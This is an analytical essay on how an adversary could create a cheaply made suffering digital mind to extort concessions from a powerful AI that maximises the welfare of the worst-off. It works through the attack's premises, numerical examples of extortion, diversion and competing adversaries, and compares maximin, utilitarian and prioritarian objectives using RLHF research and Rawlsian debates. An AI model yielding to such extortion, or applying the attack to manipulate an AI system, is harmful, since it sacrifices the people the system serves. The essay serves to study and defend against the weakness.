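# Creating suffering digital minds to steer an AI that serves the worst-off

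## AI objectives that put the worst-off first, and whom they count

Maximin is a rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off individual in each and chooses the one where that welfare is highest. An AI that followed this rule would protect people whom majorities tend to neglect, but it could be manipulated by anyone able to cheaply create a mind on a computer and make it suffer more than anybody else. The AI would then rank its options by that mind's welfare, and if only the creator could end the suffering, the AI would have a reason to give the creator whatever it takes to end it. The attack is hypothetical because no existing AI has both the objective and the power it requires, although researchers already train language models on a limited version of the objective.

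### Maximin and leximin

A welfare level is a number that represents how well things go for an individual. Suppose an AI has to choose between two policies that affect three people. The first would leave them at welfare levels of 9, 8 and 2, and the second at 5, 4 and 3. An AI that maximised total welfare would choose the first, because its total is 19 rather than 12. A maximin AI compares only the lowest level under each policy, so it would choose the second, where the lowest is 3 rather than 2. The two better-off people would lose eight points between them so that the worst-off person could gain one, and the AI would make the same choice if they stood to lose eight thousand.

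Maximin ranks some outcomes as equal that most people would not. If one policy leaves the three at 3, 4 and 9 and another leaves them at 3, 6 and 6, the minimum is 3 either way. Leximin adds a tie-break to maximin. When the worst-off fare equally well, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Leximin therefore favours the second policy here, because 6 is higher than 4. Since the two rules differ only when the minimums tie, anyone who can control the minimum can steer an AI that follows either rule.

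In economics, a social welfare function is a formula that scores outcomes for a whole society. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use such functions as a benchmark for what they call social alignment, in which an AI's goals reflect the welfare of everyone it affects and not just its operator's wishes. Their examples include maximin and the utilitarian sum. They do not endorse maximin over the others, and they warn that a bad welfare function does harm even when the people who impose it mean well.

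To apply maximin, an AI needs welfare levels that it can compare across individuals. It only needs to know who is worse off, not by how much, but it must measure everyone on the same scale. Suppose one policy gives three people welfare levels of 9, 8 and 2, and another gives them 5, 4 and 3. Maximin picks the second policy because its minimum is higher. Adding three points to the third person's scale, without changing anyone's life, makes the levels 9, 8 and 5 under the first policy and 5, 4 and 6 under the second. The minimums are now 5 and 4, so maximin picks the first policy instead.

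The AI's objective must also specify whose welfare to compare. The individuals it counts are the stakeholders, and together they form the stakeholder list. An open list adds new minds when they come into existence, and a closed list does not. Whether the list is open matters far more when the objective uses minimum welfare than when it uses average welfare. One extra person among eight billion barely changes the average, however badly off they are, but can alone determine the minimum. An open list also requires the AI to compare populations of different sizes, which the three-person examples leave out.

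### Maximin in the training of language models

Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. When a single reward model covers everybody, the preferences of large groups outweigh those of small ones.

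Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put this complaint into a theorem. They derived a lower bound on how far a model trained on one reward must fall short of the best model for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls. Learning a separate reward model for each group does not settle the matter, because developers who want one language model for everyone still have to decide how to combine the rewards. For that step Chakraborty and colleagues turned to the egalitarian rule in Amartya Sen's work on social choice, on which society should maximise the minimum utility of all individuals. Their objective is

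$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u \in U}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the language model's way of responding to prompts, $U$ is the set of groups, and $r_u(x,y)$ is the reward that group $u$'s model gives to response $y$ when the prompt is $x$. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, the one training started from. The goal is a policy that makes the lowest group's expected reward as high as possible without ending up too far from that model.

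The algorithm first sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refitting the models, and repeating until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to increase that reward.

In their main experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, as the base model and GPT-4 in place of human annotators. They built three pairs of groups with opposed preferences and trained on 60 simulated users from each pair. The algorithm had placed every user in the right group after four rounds of sorting. They tested the tuned models on 50 prompts, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer beat the base model's. For comparison, they trained ordinary single-reward models on data in which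 the first group outnumbered the second by various ratios. The table gives win rates in per cent, for the first group and then the second.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, groups equal | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The right-hand column clearly shows the neglect of minorities, since at 10:1 the small group does worse than it would with the untuned model. The case for maximin is weaker than the contrast between the outer columns suggests. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even mix of users for their method, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where five of the six gains are below three points. With only 50 prompts, a single answer changes the score by about two points.

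### What has followed since 2024

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe MaxMin-RLHF as the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences, but found that it can fail small groups. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's data, so a small group gets a poor one, and the AI is then trained on a distorted picture of what the group wants. When they reran an earlier small experiment with film reviews, the minority came near parity with the majority only once it made up about 20% of the population. Their remedy keeps the maximin objective but uses everyone's data to learn the features that groups share. They report gains of up to 20% in win rate.

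Comparability has caused trouble too. Pairwise choices show how strongly a group prefers one response to another, but not how well off the group is, so the zero point of each learned reward is arbitrary. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, spell out the consequence: if one reward function gives every response a lower score than the other functions do, the maximin policy will depend largely on that function and ignore the rest. They correct for this by shifting each reward, prompt by prompt, so that no function can lie below another everywhere. The shift also wipes out real differences in level, since a group that is worse off by the same amount whatever the model does will look no worse off than anyone else. For chatbot preferences that may be a fair price. For an AI whose purpose is to help the worst-off it would defeat the object, and without such a correction an individual who is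 truly at the bottom under almost every option has the same hold on the policy as a badly scaled reward function. (The main aim of *MPO* is economy. It blends models that developers have already tuned to single preferences, and in tests it matched MaxMin-RLHF or did slightly better at much lower cost.)

Later work often treats maximin as one extreme of an adjustable rule. *Projection Optimization* (2025) connects it to the extreme case of a family of rules for combining objectives. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study which people to ask for feedback when human labels are expensive. They score an allocation by how accurately the training data represent each person, with an adjustable aversion to inequality that makes the score a plain average at one setting. They prove that once the aversion is strong enough, the best allocation is the one that maximises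 the minimum, provided that only one allocation does so. *APPA* (2026), on fair RLHF with data spread over many holders, uses the minimum for evaluation, reporting the worst-served group's score beside the average.

The motive also persists. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) repeats the charge that averaging lets majorities dominate, and adds that an AI that plans and acts over many steps can neglect the same minority repeatedly. But some researchers now respond with other rules. *TriAlign* (2026) adds a term based on Nash social welfare, the product of the groups' rewards. A low reward for one group lowers the product, but gains to the other groups still raise it, so the worst-off group gets much of the weight but not all of it.

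In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) aim to protect all groups at once, not only the lowest. They limit how far each group's welfare can fall below the best that group could get from any single fixed mix of responses. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, the ratio of best to actual welfare for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. Their method can do this because a chatbot can give different users different answers. An AI that must make one decision for everybody, such as where to send a fixed stock of resources, cannot do this, so maximin and its rivals come into real conflict.

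### Closed lists and open lists

All of these methods use a fixed list of stakeholders. Chakraborty and colleagues take the minimum over a finite set of groups of human annotators, and Brodkey and colleagues specify their groups before training starts. An annotator may still gain by misreporting preferences, which is a provable weakness of MaxMin-RLHF, but nobody can add a stakeholder to the finished model by creating a new mind. Doing so would also gain little, because the model only produces text and the drift penalty keeps it near its starting point whichever group is lowest.

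The attack concerns an AI with far more power and an open list. The nearest thing to it in economics is a case that Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider. They imagine a transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, which has taken over the main decisions in the economy. They ask what would follow if it maximised total welfare, average welfare, or the welfare of the least well-off individual alone. They call the last case Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. In that case the AI maximises, over time, the utility of

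$$\min\{c_1(t), c_2(t), \ldots, c_N(t)\}$$

where $c_i(t)$ is the consumption of person $i$ at time $t$ and $N$ is the size of the population. Such an AI would move consumption from rich to poor until everyone had the same amount. Growiec and Prettner do not recommend it. They set the three cases side by side to show that even an AI with broadly humane goals could produce bad outcomes for many people, depending on the exact form of its welfare function.

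They also point out that a sufficiently powerful AI could control how many people there are, so actions can change who is on the list. But their list includes only humans and measures their consumption. For the attack to work, the objective has to count any being that can suffer. That further step is natural for designers who choose maximin, because if the aim is to help whoever fares worst, it is awkward to leave out a sufferer because of what it runs on.

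### Digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has experiences that can be good or bad for it. Nobody has shown that any such mind exists. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), most academic experts agree that current AI systems are not conscious, though some argue that conscious systems are a realistic possibility in the future.

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, forecasters and researchers on AI or digital minds. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as great as a human's. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimates of the chance that they would be created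 were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

These figures deserve caution because, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They point to the larger survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, where the median estimate among both AI researchers and the American public was that AI with subjective experience becomes as likely as not by 2050. The agreement between the surveys is some evidence that the date does not just reflect whom Caviola and Saad asked, but the estimates are still guesses about a question that no existing test can settle.

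The cost of making such minds matters as much to the attack as the date when they become possible. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimates implied that, within five years of that first mind, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Respondents were split on whether people would create digital minds deliberately or as a by-product of other work. If the growth estimates are anywhere near right, one more mind would soon cost so little that a person who wanted a victim could afford to make one.

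## How one created victim can redirect a maximin AI

No published work appears to state in full the attack in which an adversary creates a victim to steer a maximin AI. Most parts of the attack, however, come from an old argument among economists and philosophers over John Rawls's theory of justice, and assembling them takes five premises:

1. The stakeholder list is open, so a new mind counts from the moment it exists.
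2. Welfare has no floor, or has one far below the level of the worst-off existing person.
3. A miserable mind is cheap to create.
4. The adversary controls whether that mind gets relief.
5. The AI decides case by case, taking the mind's existence as given.

If all five hold, the adversary can obtain any concession that leaves everyone, including the victim, better off than the victim would be without it. The argument also assumes that the AI has something the adversary wants and that it believes the victim is real, which is a separate problem.

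### A worked example

Suppose A, B and C have welfare levels of 80, 60 and 50, and an adversary wants something that would cut those levels to 40, 30 and 20. A maximin AI would refuse a plain request, because the minimum would fall from 50 to 20. The adversary then creates D, a digital mind that will stay at −10 if the AI refuses and rise to 0 if it concedes.

| | A | B | C | D | Minimum | Total |
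|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 80 | 60 | 50 | −10 | −10 | 180 |
| Concede | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The AI now concedes, because 0 is higher than −10. Leximin gives the same answer, since the minimums differ. A, B and C lose a total of 100 points so that D can gain 10.

The adversary could have demanded a larger concession. Even if it took A, B and C down to −9 each, the AI would still agree, because the minimum would be −9 instead of −10. The adversary can then return D to −10 and make a new demand on whatever A, B and C have left. D's level limits how far these demands can go, so the adversary can extract more by making D more miserable.

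### What happens when a premise fails

With a closed list, the AI ignores D's suffering, so it goes back to comparing 50 with 20 and refuses. But it also ignores every other mind that comes into existence after the list closes, including ordinary children. An adversary can still torment somebody already on the list, though this is harder because kidnapping a person is dangerous, while D might be a program on a rented computer.

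A floor on welfare protects a plain maximin AI if someone is already at that floor. Suppose that E, an existing person beyond anyone's help, is at −50 whatever the AI does. If the created victim, D, is at −10 when the AI refuses, the minimum is −50 under both options, and a plain maximin AI has no reason to concede. The adversary can get around this by pushing D down to −60, unless −50 is the lowest possible level. A leximin AI concedes even with D at −10. Since E's level is the same either way, it compares the second worst-off, and D is at −10 if it refuses and 0 if it concedes. Leximin is easier to attack than plain maximin because D need only be the worst-off of those whose welfare depends on the decision.

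Nobody knows whether welfare has a lowest possible level. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, assume for their proofs that it does, and set that level at zero. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, speculate that designers of digital minds might create misery outside the range of human experience.

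An adversary would create D only if doing so cost no more than the concession was worth. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be cheap, because software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it. They think a humanlike digital mind will probably cost far less to sustain than a human body, though they argue from general facts about computing because there is no working example to price. The adversary has to pay for only one mind to redirect a maximin AI, so even a fairly expensive one might be worth creating.

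The adversary must also keep D somewhere the AI cannot reach. If the AI could easily relieve D itself, it would do so and leave A, B and C where they were. Deleting D might be another way out, though it has its own difficulties. Distrusting the adversary does little to protect an AI that maximises the expected minimum. Conceding achieves nothing if D gets no relief, but even a one in a hundred chance of the promised relief would raise the expected minimum from −10 to −9.9, so the AI would still concede.

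The AI in the example treats D's existence as settled. The adversary would have had less reason to create D if it had known in advance that the AI would refuse. But once D exists, refusing leaves the minimum at −10, so an AI that judges each decision by its own results will comply.

### Utilitarian and prioritarian objectives

A total utilitarian AI, which adds up everyone's welfare, refuses the same demand because the total is 180 if it refuses and 90 if it gives in. Giving in lowers the combined welfare of A, B and C by 100 points, and relieving each victim adds 10, so the adversary needs more than ten victims. That threshold rises with the population. With $k$ copies each of A, B and C, the loss is $100k$ points and the adversary needs more than $10k$ victims, while a maximin AI still gives in to one. For eight billion people in the same proportions, the utilitarian threshold is about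 27 billion victims.

Prioritarianism lies between these two objectives. It gives gains more weight the worse off the recipient is, but the extra weight is finite. One simple version ranks outcomes by

$$\sum_i g(w_i), \qquad g(w) = -e^{-w/\tau}$$

where $w_i$ is the welfare of individual $i$ and $\tau$ sets how fast the priority fades as people become better off. At $\tau = 50$, an extra point for someone at 0 counts about 2.7 times as much as an extra point for someone at 50. At $\tau = 20$ it counts about 12 times as much. As $\tau$ grows the ranking approaches the utilitarian one, and as it shrinks the ranking approaches leximin.

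The economist Kenneth Arrow had already shown that such a bridge exists. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, built increasing aversion to risk into a sum of utilities and arrived at

$$W = \left(\sum_i U_i^{-a}\right)^{-1/a}$$

which tends to the lowest utility as $a$ grows. His formula needs positive welfare levels, so it cannot handle D at −10, whereas the exponential version can.

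The next table gives the smallest number of victims that would make each kind of AI concede, if every victim is at −10 and relief brings it to 0. If the adversary creates only one victim, that victim would have to be below the level in the last column to make the AI concede.

| Objective | Victims needed, 3 people | Victims needed, 3,000 people | Level of a lone victim, 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
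| Total utilitarian | 11 | 10,001 | −100,000 |
| Prioritarian, τ = 50 | 4 | 3,602 | about −334 |
| Prioritarian, τ = 20 | 1 | 889 | about −127 |
| Maximin or leximin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Finite priority protects well against many mildly unhappy victims but much less well against one extremely unhappy victim, because under this formula the weight on each point, though finite, grows exponentially as the victim's welfare falls. Against eight billion people, one victim at about −1,075 would redirect the AI with $\tau = 50$, while a utilitarian AI would change course only if the victim were below −267 billion. A designer could cap the weight so that no point counted for more than $m$ times as much as another. The adversary would then need more than $10k/m$ victims at −10, a number that grows with the population.

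A cap has its own drawback. People who worry about neglected minorities may want a rule on which a gain to a worst-off person outweighs a sufficiently small loss to each of the best-off, however many of them there are, while those who worry about created victims will want large enough gains to everyone else to outweigh a trivial loss to one person. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that no rule can do both if it meets three conditions that are hard to reject: an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it, "better than" never forms a cycle, and multiplying the populations of two outcomes by the same number doesn't change which is better. Leximin fails the second demand because it never lets gains to others outweigh a loss to the worst-off. Utilitarian and prioritarian rules, capped or not, fail the first because they let tiny losses to enough well-off people outweigh a worst-off person's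 gain.

An adversary can exploit the side of this conflict that protects minorities. If one person's gain outweighs a small enough loss to each of the best-off, however many there are, then creating one victim can lead the AI to impose that small loss on all of them for the victim's benefit, and these losses add up across billions of people.

The proof leaves one way to satisfy both demands, which is to violate the condition about multiplying populations. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule that does this. It ranks people from best-off to worst-off and doubles the weight at each step, so the best-off person's welfare counts once, the next person's twice, the next one's four times, and so on. In the example with A, B, C and D, it does better than maximin, since refusing scores 320 and conceding 180. But three victims at −10 would make it concede, however many copies of A, B and C there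 were.

### Extortion, diversion and indifference

In all these cases the attack is extortion, because D's relief depends on a concession. A victim can also distort a maximin AI's choices when nobody demands anything. Suppose D is at −10 and is so hard to help that the others lose 100 points between them for each point D gains. The AI would keep taking points from whoever had the most until all four were equal, at about −7.9. By then A, B and C would have lost about 214 points in total, and D would have gained about two.

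This diversion can happen without an adversary, although a saboteur who wanted to stop the AI from serving A, B and C would have good reason to cause it. A policy of refusing demands would not prevent it, because nobody has to make a demand.

If nothing can help D, the minimum is −10 whatever the AI does, so plain maximin gives the AI no reason to protect anyone else from a harm that leaves them above D. It is indifferent between an outcome in which the others have 80, 60 and 50 and one in which they have 40, 30 and 20, or even −9, −9 and −9. Leximin fixes this by comparing the next worst-off when D is tied, so the AI chooses the outcome in which C has 50.

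In practice the AI could seldom be certain that D was beyond help. Without that certainty, it would no longer be indifferent and would again divert resources to D. A research project with a one in a million chance of bringing D from −10 to 0 would raise the expected minimum by 0.00001. A maximin AI would fund it ahead of anything that benefited only A, B and C, as would a leximin AI that applied its rule to expected levels.

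### When adversaries compete

Suppose two adversaries, X and Y, make demands and the AI can meet only one of them. X's victim is at −10 and Y's is at −20, and each adversary promises to raise its victim to 0 if its demand is met. Meeting X's demand would leave the minimum at −20, while meeting Y's would raise it to −10, so the AI meets Y's. X can reverse this choice by lowering its own victim to −30. Each adversary therefore has a reason to make its victim suffer more than its rival's, and if the loser carries out its threat, its victim goes on suffering.

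If welfare has a floor, this race could stop there. With both victims at the floor, meeting only one adversary's demand would leave the minimum unchanged, so a plain maximin AI would have no reason to do it. A leximin AI would still meet one demand, and would favour the one that left the worst-off of A, B and C better off, so the adversaries would have to compete by asking for less. If the AI could meet both demands, however, it would do so, because only that would raise the minimum above the floor, and A, B and C would bear the combined losses.

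If a third party created a victim at the lowest possible level of welfare and refused ever to relieve it, a plain maximin AI could no longer be extorted, because no concession to an extortionist could change the minimum. The AI would also become indifferent to nearly everything else.

### Older objections to maximin

Economists found the main weakness in maximin soon after Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, without considering anyone who might exploit it. Rawls had argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged, which he called the difference principle. Arrow read this principle as maximin and objected that it gives the worst-off person absolute priority. He imagined medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that everyone else is reduced to poverty. Maximin would apparently require these procedures.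 He also argued that a person who can take little pleasure in anything may well be the worst-off and so become "the touchstone of distribution policy", although extra income would do that person little good.

Rawls thought such conflicts would not arise in practice because he took society to be close-knit, meaning that the worst-off gain when the better-off do. Arrow found this plainly false as a general claim, since a government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. Where the claim does hold, he added, maximin and the utilitarian sum recommend the same policies. He concluded that maximin would have unacceptable consequences in a world where the two really differed. An adversary can make them differ by arranging that D gains only when everyone else loses.

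The economist John Harsanyi objected to maximin as a rule for decisions under uncertainty. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, begins with someone choosing between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. A person who judged each option by its worst possible outcome would have to stay in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from the decision rule, and that his reasons for the standard did not depend on the rule. A maximin AI applies the distributive standard, so Harsanyi's example does not count against it.

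In two of Harsanyi's other cases, the difference principle requires a small benefit to the worse-off person over a larger benefit to someone else. In the first, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would gain many years, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The principle gives the drug to the patient with cancer. In the second, society can afford either advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician or training that would bring a very slight improvement to a person with a severe intellectual disability. The principle requires the training, and Harsanyi argued that it would still favor the person with the disability even if financing an expensive treatment meant denying higher education to many people.

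Philosophers have called the general problem a bottomless pit. Wong discusses it in *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, where she proposes adding a principle of need to Rawls's theory. The principle would require society to give people what they need to develop their capacities for moral reasoning and for choosing a way of life. The objection is that society might then have to exhaust its resources on people who will never develop these capacities. Wong answers that this assumes success is very unlikely and that whatever one person receives is lost to everyone else. Neither assumption is generally true. Infants usually develop these capacities, and some resources benefit several people at once, such as a music lesson that others can listen to. She adds that doctors have often been badly wrong about who could learn.

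Her answer works for the cases that interest her, but an adversary could choose a victim for whom both assumptions hold. It also matters that the usual examples concern disabled people. *Disability and Justice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) observes that theorists have only recently begun to treat disability as more than a convenient example or a test of intuitions. The structural problem arises whenever helping the worst-off individual takes a very large amount of resources, whether or not that individual is disabled.

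Utilitarianism has a similar problem with what the philosopher Robert Nozick called "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. A utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to the monster. D differs from the monster because a maximin AI would give it resources even if it gained almost nothing from them. A maximin AI would not favor a blissful monster, because the monster is not the worst-off, and a utilitarian AI would redirect few resources to one ordinary victim.

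Digital minds could make it practical to create utility monsters. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a mind that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they list several ways to create one. Copying may be the simplest. They cite Derek Parfit's point that a population millions of times larger is easier to imagine than a life millions of times better than the best human life. Another way is to increase speed, and they think suitable hardware could run a humanlike mind thousands of times faster than a brain.

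Both routes also work for suffering. A utilitarian AI that measured welfare over subjective time would count a victim running a thousand times faster as a thousand ordinary victims, and eleven such victims would be enough to steer it against 3,000 people. Technology may therefore reduce the number of victims needed to steer a utilitarian AI. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that most reasonable non-utilitarian views are vulnerable to some degree, because minds with very strong claims to scarce resources would reduce what humans could justifiably keep.

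### The Rawlsian replies

Rawls's principles govern the choice of social institutions, as Arrow noted, and leave particular allocations to the rules of those institutions. Rawls never proposed applying maximin to each decision in turn. He answered the antibiotic case in the same way, writing in 1974 that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle". In a postscript, Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense". He argued that one can ask the same question about a health service with hundreds of thousands of patients, and that nobody has explained why the basic principles of morality should change with the number of people involved.

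Harsanyi is right that size alone does not settle the question, but the reply can also rest on incentives, which matter directly to this attack. A society that chooses its rules in advance can consider what behaviour they will encourage, and a rule of giving in to whoever holds the most miserable victim would encourage people to make victims. An AI that takes D as given and compares two outcomes ignores that incentive. A Rawlsian could therefore reject the fifth premise and still accept maximin as a standard for institutions.

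Rawls also had a group in mind rather than the single worst-off individual. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, quote him as saying that the parties to the social contract do not think of the least advantaged "as literally the worst off individual". He suggested, for instance, counting everyone with less than half the median income and wealth as the least advantaged, and adding up or averaging their prospects. D would barely change an average taken over millions of poor people.

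How well this works depends on how the worst-off group is defined. Tungodden and Vallentyne show that many natural definitions imply something close to leximin. Suppose the cutoff for the group never falls when no one's benefits fall, always excludes the best-off unless all are equal, and includes everyone else once the best-off have enough. Counting everyone below the average meets these conditions. Then, if gains within the group take absolute priority and "more just than" has no cycles, an outcome that is worse for the single worst-off person can never be more just. They assume a fixed population, so the result does not cover minds that an adversary adds.

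A rule with a fixed welfare cutoff can avoid this result. One such rule that Tungodden and Vallentyne discuss adds up everyone's welfare but ignores the part of each person's welfare above the cutoff, except to break ties. In the example, a cutoff of 50 gives totals of 140 for refusing and 90 for conceding, so the AI refuses. With a cutoff of 20, the totals are 50 and 60, so it concedes, because the loss to A, B and C is entirely above the cutoff. When there is only one victim, such an AI would refuse if conceding pushed enough other people far enough below the cutoff, but it could still concede when they would lose everything they had above it.

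Finally, a Rawlsian might reply that the principle does not cover D, because it sets terms for people who cooperate and D contributes nothing to anyone. Rawls assumed that citizens are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", and he described justice as fairness as a theory of human justice. Martha Nussbaum has criticised that assumption for setting aside people with severe cognitive disabilities. Wong defends Rawls by reading the principle as covering anyone with the potential for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life, whether or not they have developed it. If designers extended that reading to digital minds, an adversary could satisfy it by making D a copy of an ordinary human mind.

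*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) examines Rawls's later defence of the difference principle as a form of reciprocity. On that defence, people measure what they gain from cooperation against an equal division of income and wealth, not against their situation in an unjust society, where past injustice would have given some of them more bargaining power and so tainted their gains. The adversary's gain is tainted in much the same way, because it comes from the power to hurt D. A Rawlsian can condemn it on that ground without denying that D counts, but D will still be at −10 if the AI refuses.

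## What maximin says when new minds can be created or deleted

Besides refusing or conceding, the AI could stop the adversary from creating D, or switch D off afterwards. Ordinary maximin cannot assess either move, because it only compares outcomes that contain the same people, or at least the same number of people. It can compare refusing with conceding once D exists, because all four are present either way. Comparing a world of three people with a world of four requires extending the rule.

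Economists and philosophers have extended maximin in several ways, though they were thinking about births and natural resources rather than extortion. They usually measure welfare over a whole life and set zero at a neutral life. *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) defines a neutral life as one that is neither better nor worse for the person living it than a life without any experiences.

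### Comparing minimums and ignoring numbers

The simplest extension compares the lowest welfare level in each population and ignores how many people there are. *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size* (Bossert 1990) derives such a rule from axioms. If A, B and C have welfare levels of 80, 60 and 50, adding a fourth person at 55 makes no difference. Adding one at 45 makes the outcome worse, even if 45 is a very good life.

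Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, considers it a serious drawback that this maximin rule ranks any population below a single person who is better off than its worst-off member. One person at a welfare level of 51 would be better than ten billion people at 1,000 and one more at 50. A leximin rule that Gustaf Arrhenius discusses has the same implication, since it also starts with the worst-off. The two rules differ over ties. If the two worst-off people are at 50 and 60, adding another person at 50 leaves the minimum unchanged, but leximin then compares the second worst-off, who would be at 50 instead of 60, and counts the addition as a loss.

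In *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, Asheim and Zuber (2018) call this preference for a tiny, well-off population the reversed repugnant conclusion. The name refers to Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than any given population with excellent lives. Asheim and Zuber trace the reversed version to the absolute priority that maximin gives a single worst-off person when the population is fixed.

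### Critical levels

In *Leximin population ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) favour a different extension, critical-level leximin. A critical level is a welfare level at which adding one person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Critical-level leximin compares populations of different sizes by adding imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller one until the sizes match, then applying leximin (Arlegi and Nieto, 2012, *Egalitarianism, Variable Population and Monotonic Critical Level*).

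With a critical level of 20, the world of A, B and C is evaluated as 80, 60, 50 and 20, where the 20 stands in for a fourth person who doesn't exist. Adding a real fourth person at 45 is therefore an improvement, and adding D at −10 is a loss. Adding a good life is no longer a loss merely because it falls below the present minimum.

This rule has a bad consequence of its own, as Zuber points out and so do Asheim and Zuber. It ranks any population with excellent lives below a population with one more person in which everyone is barely above the critical level. If the critical level is 20, three people at 100 count as 100, 100, 100 and 20 when compared with four people, so four people at 21 are better. An adversary could exploit this without hurting anyone directly, by offering to create one contented mind at 21 if the AI let A, B and C fall to 21 as well. The AI would agree, because if it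 refused, the rule would count the missing fourth person as being at 20.

### Weighting the minimum by population size

Zuber tries to avoid both problems by multiplying the minimum by a weight that depends on the number of people. If $m$ is the lowest welfare level and $n$ the size of the population, the score is

$$\Pi(n,m)=\begin{cases}\kappa_n\, m & \text{if } m>0\\ m & \text{if } m\le 0\end{cases}$$

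where $\kappa_1=1$ and the weights never fall as $n$ grows. One of his examples sets $\kappa_n=1+\theta+\dots+\theta^{n-1}$. At $\theta=1/2$ the weights for one to four people are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they never reach 2. A, B and C then score 1.75 × 50, or 87.5. Adding a fourth person at 48 raises the score to 90 although the minimum falls, while adding one at 45 lowers it to about 84.

Zuber proves that such a rule avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if the weights have an upper limit, as they do here. But because of that limit, adding one person hardly changes the weight of a large population. In a population of eight billion, adding a newborn would count as an improvement only if the newborn's welfare were almost exactly at the present minimum or above it, so for single births the rule is nearly the same as Bossert's.

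The weights do not apply below zero, so with D at −10, the score is −10 whether D is the only victim or one of a billion at that level. An AI that followed this rule would have no reason to stop the adversary from making more victims, as long as none was worse off than D. Zuber grants that this is probably not a good feature and offers a leximin version that treats every added life below zero as a loss.

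### The despotism of the worst-off

Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two "Despotic" Conclusions in Population Ethics*, examines how much power such rules give to one person. He compares groups that might join an existing population without affecting it, and considers only people whose welfare is above the critical level. He starts with a family of rules that add up welfare above that level, with an adjustable aversion to inequality.

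In Subramanian's example, each member of a rich group has 10,001 times the critical level, and each member of a poorer group has 1.1 times. With no aversion to inequality, one member of the rich group outweighs nearly 100,000 members of the poorer group. As the aversion increases, the rich group must be 9% as large as the poorer group to outweigh it, then 61%, and in the limit equally large. Subramanian wants the larger group to outweigh the smaller one whenever everyone in both has a worthwhile life, which happens only in that limit.

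He identifies the limit with maximin and derives what he calls the Despotism of the Worst-Off: a group of several people is worse than a single newcomer if its worst-off member is slightly worse off than that newcomer, however well the others live. This conclusion does not follow from his formula, which becomes critical-level leximin in the limit. Suppose the critical level is 20, and compare a group of nine people at 1,000 and one at 40 with a lone newcomer at 41. Critical-level leximin adds nine imaginary people at 20 to the newcomer and so ranks the group of ten higher. The newcomer ranks higher only under a rule that compares the groups' minimums and ignores their sizes. The objection therefore applies to Bossert's maximin and the leximin that Arrhenius discusses, but not to critical-level leximin.

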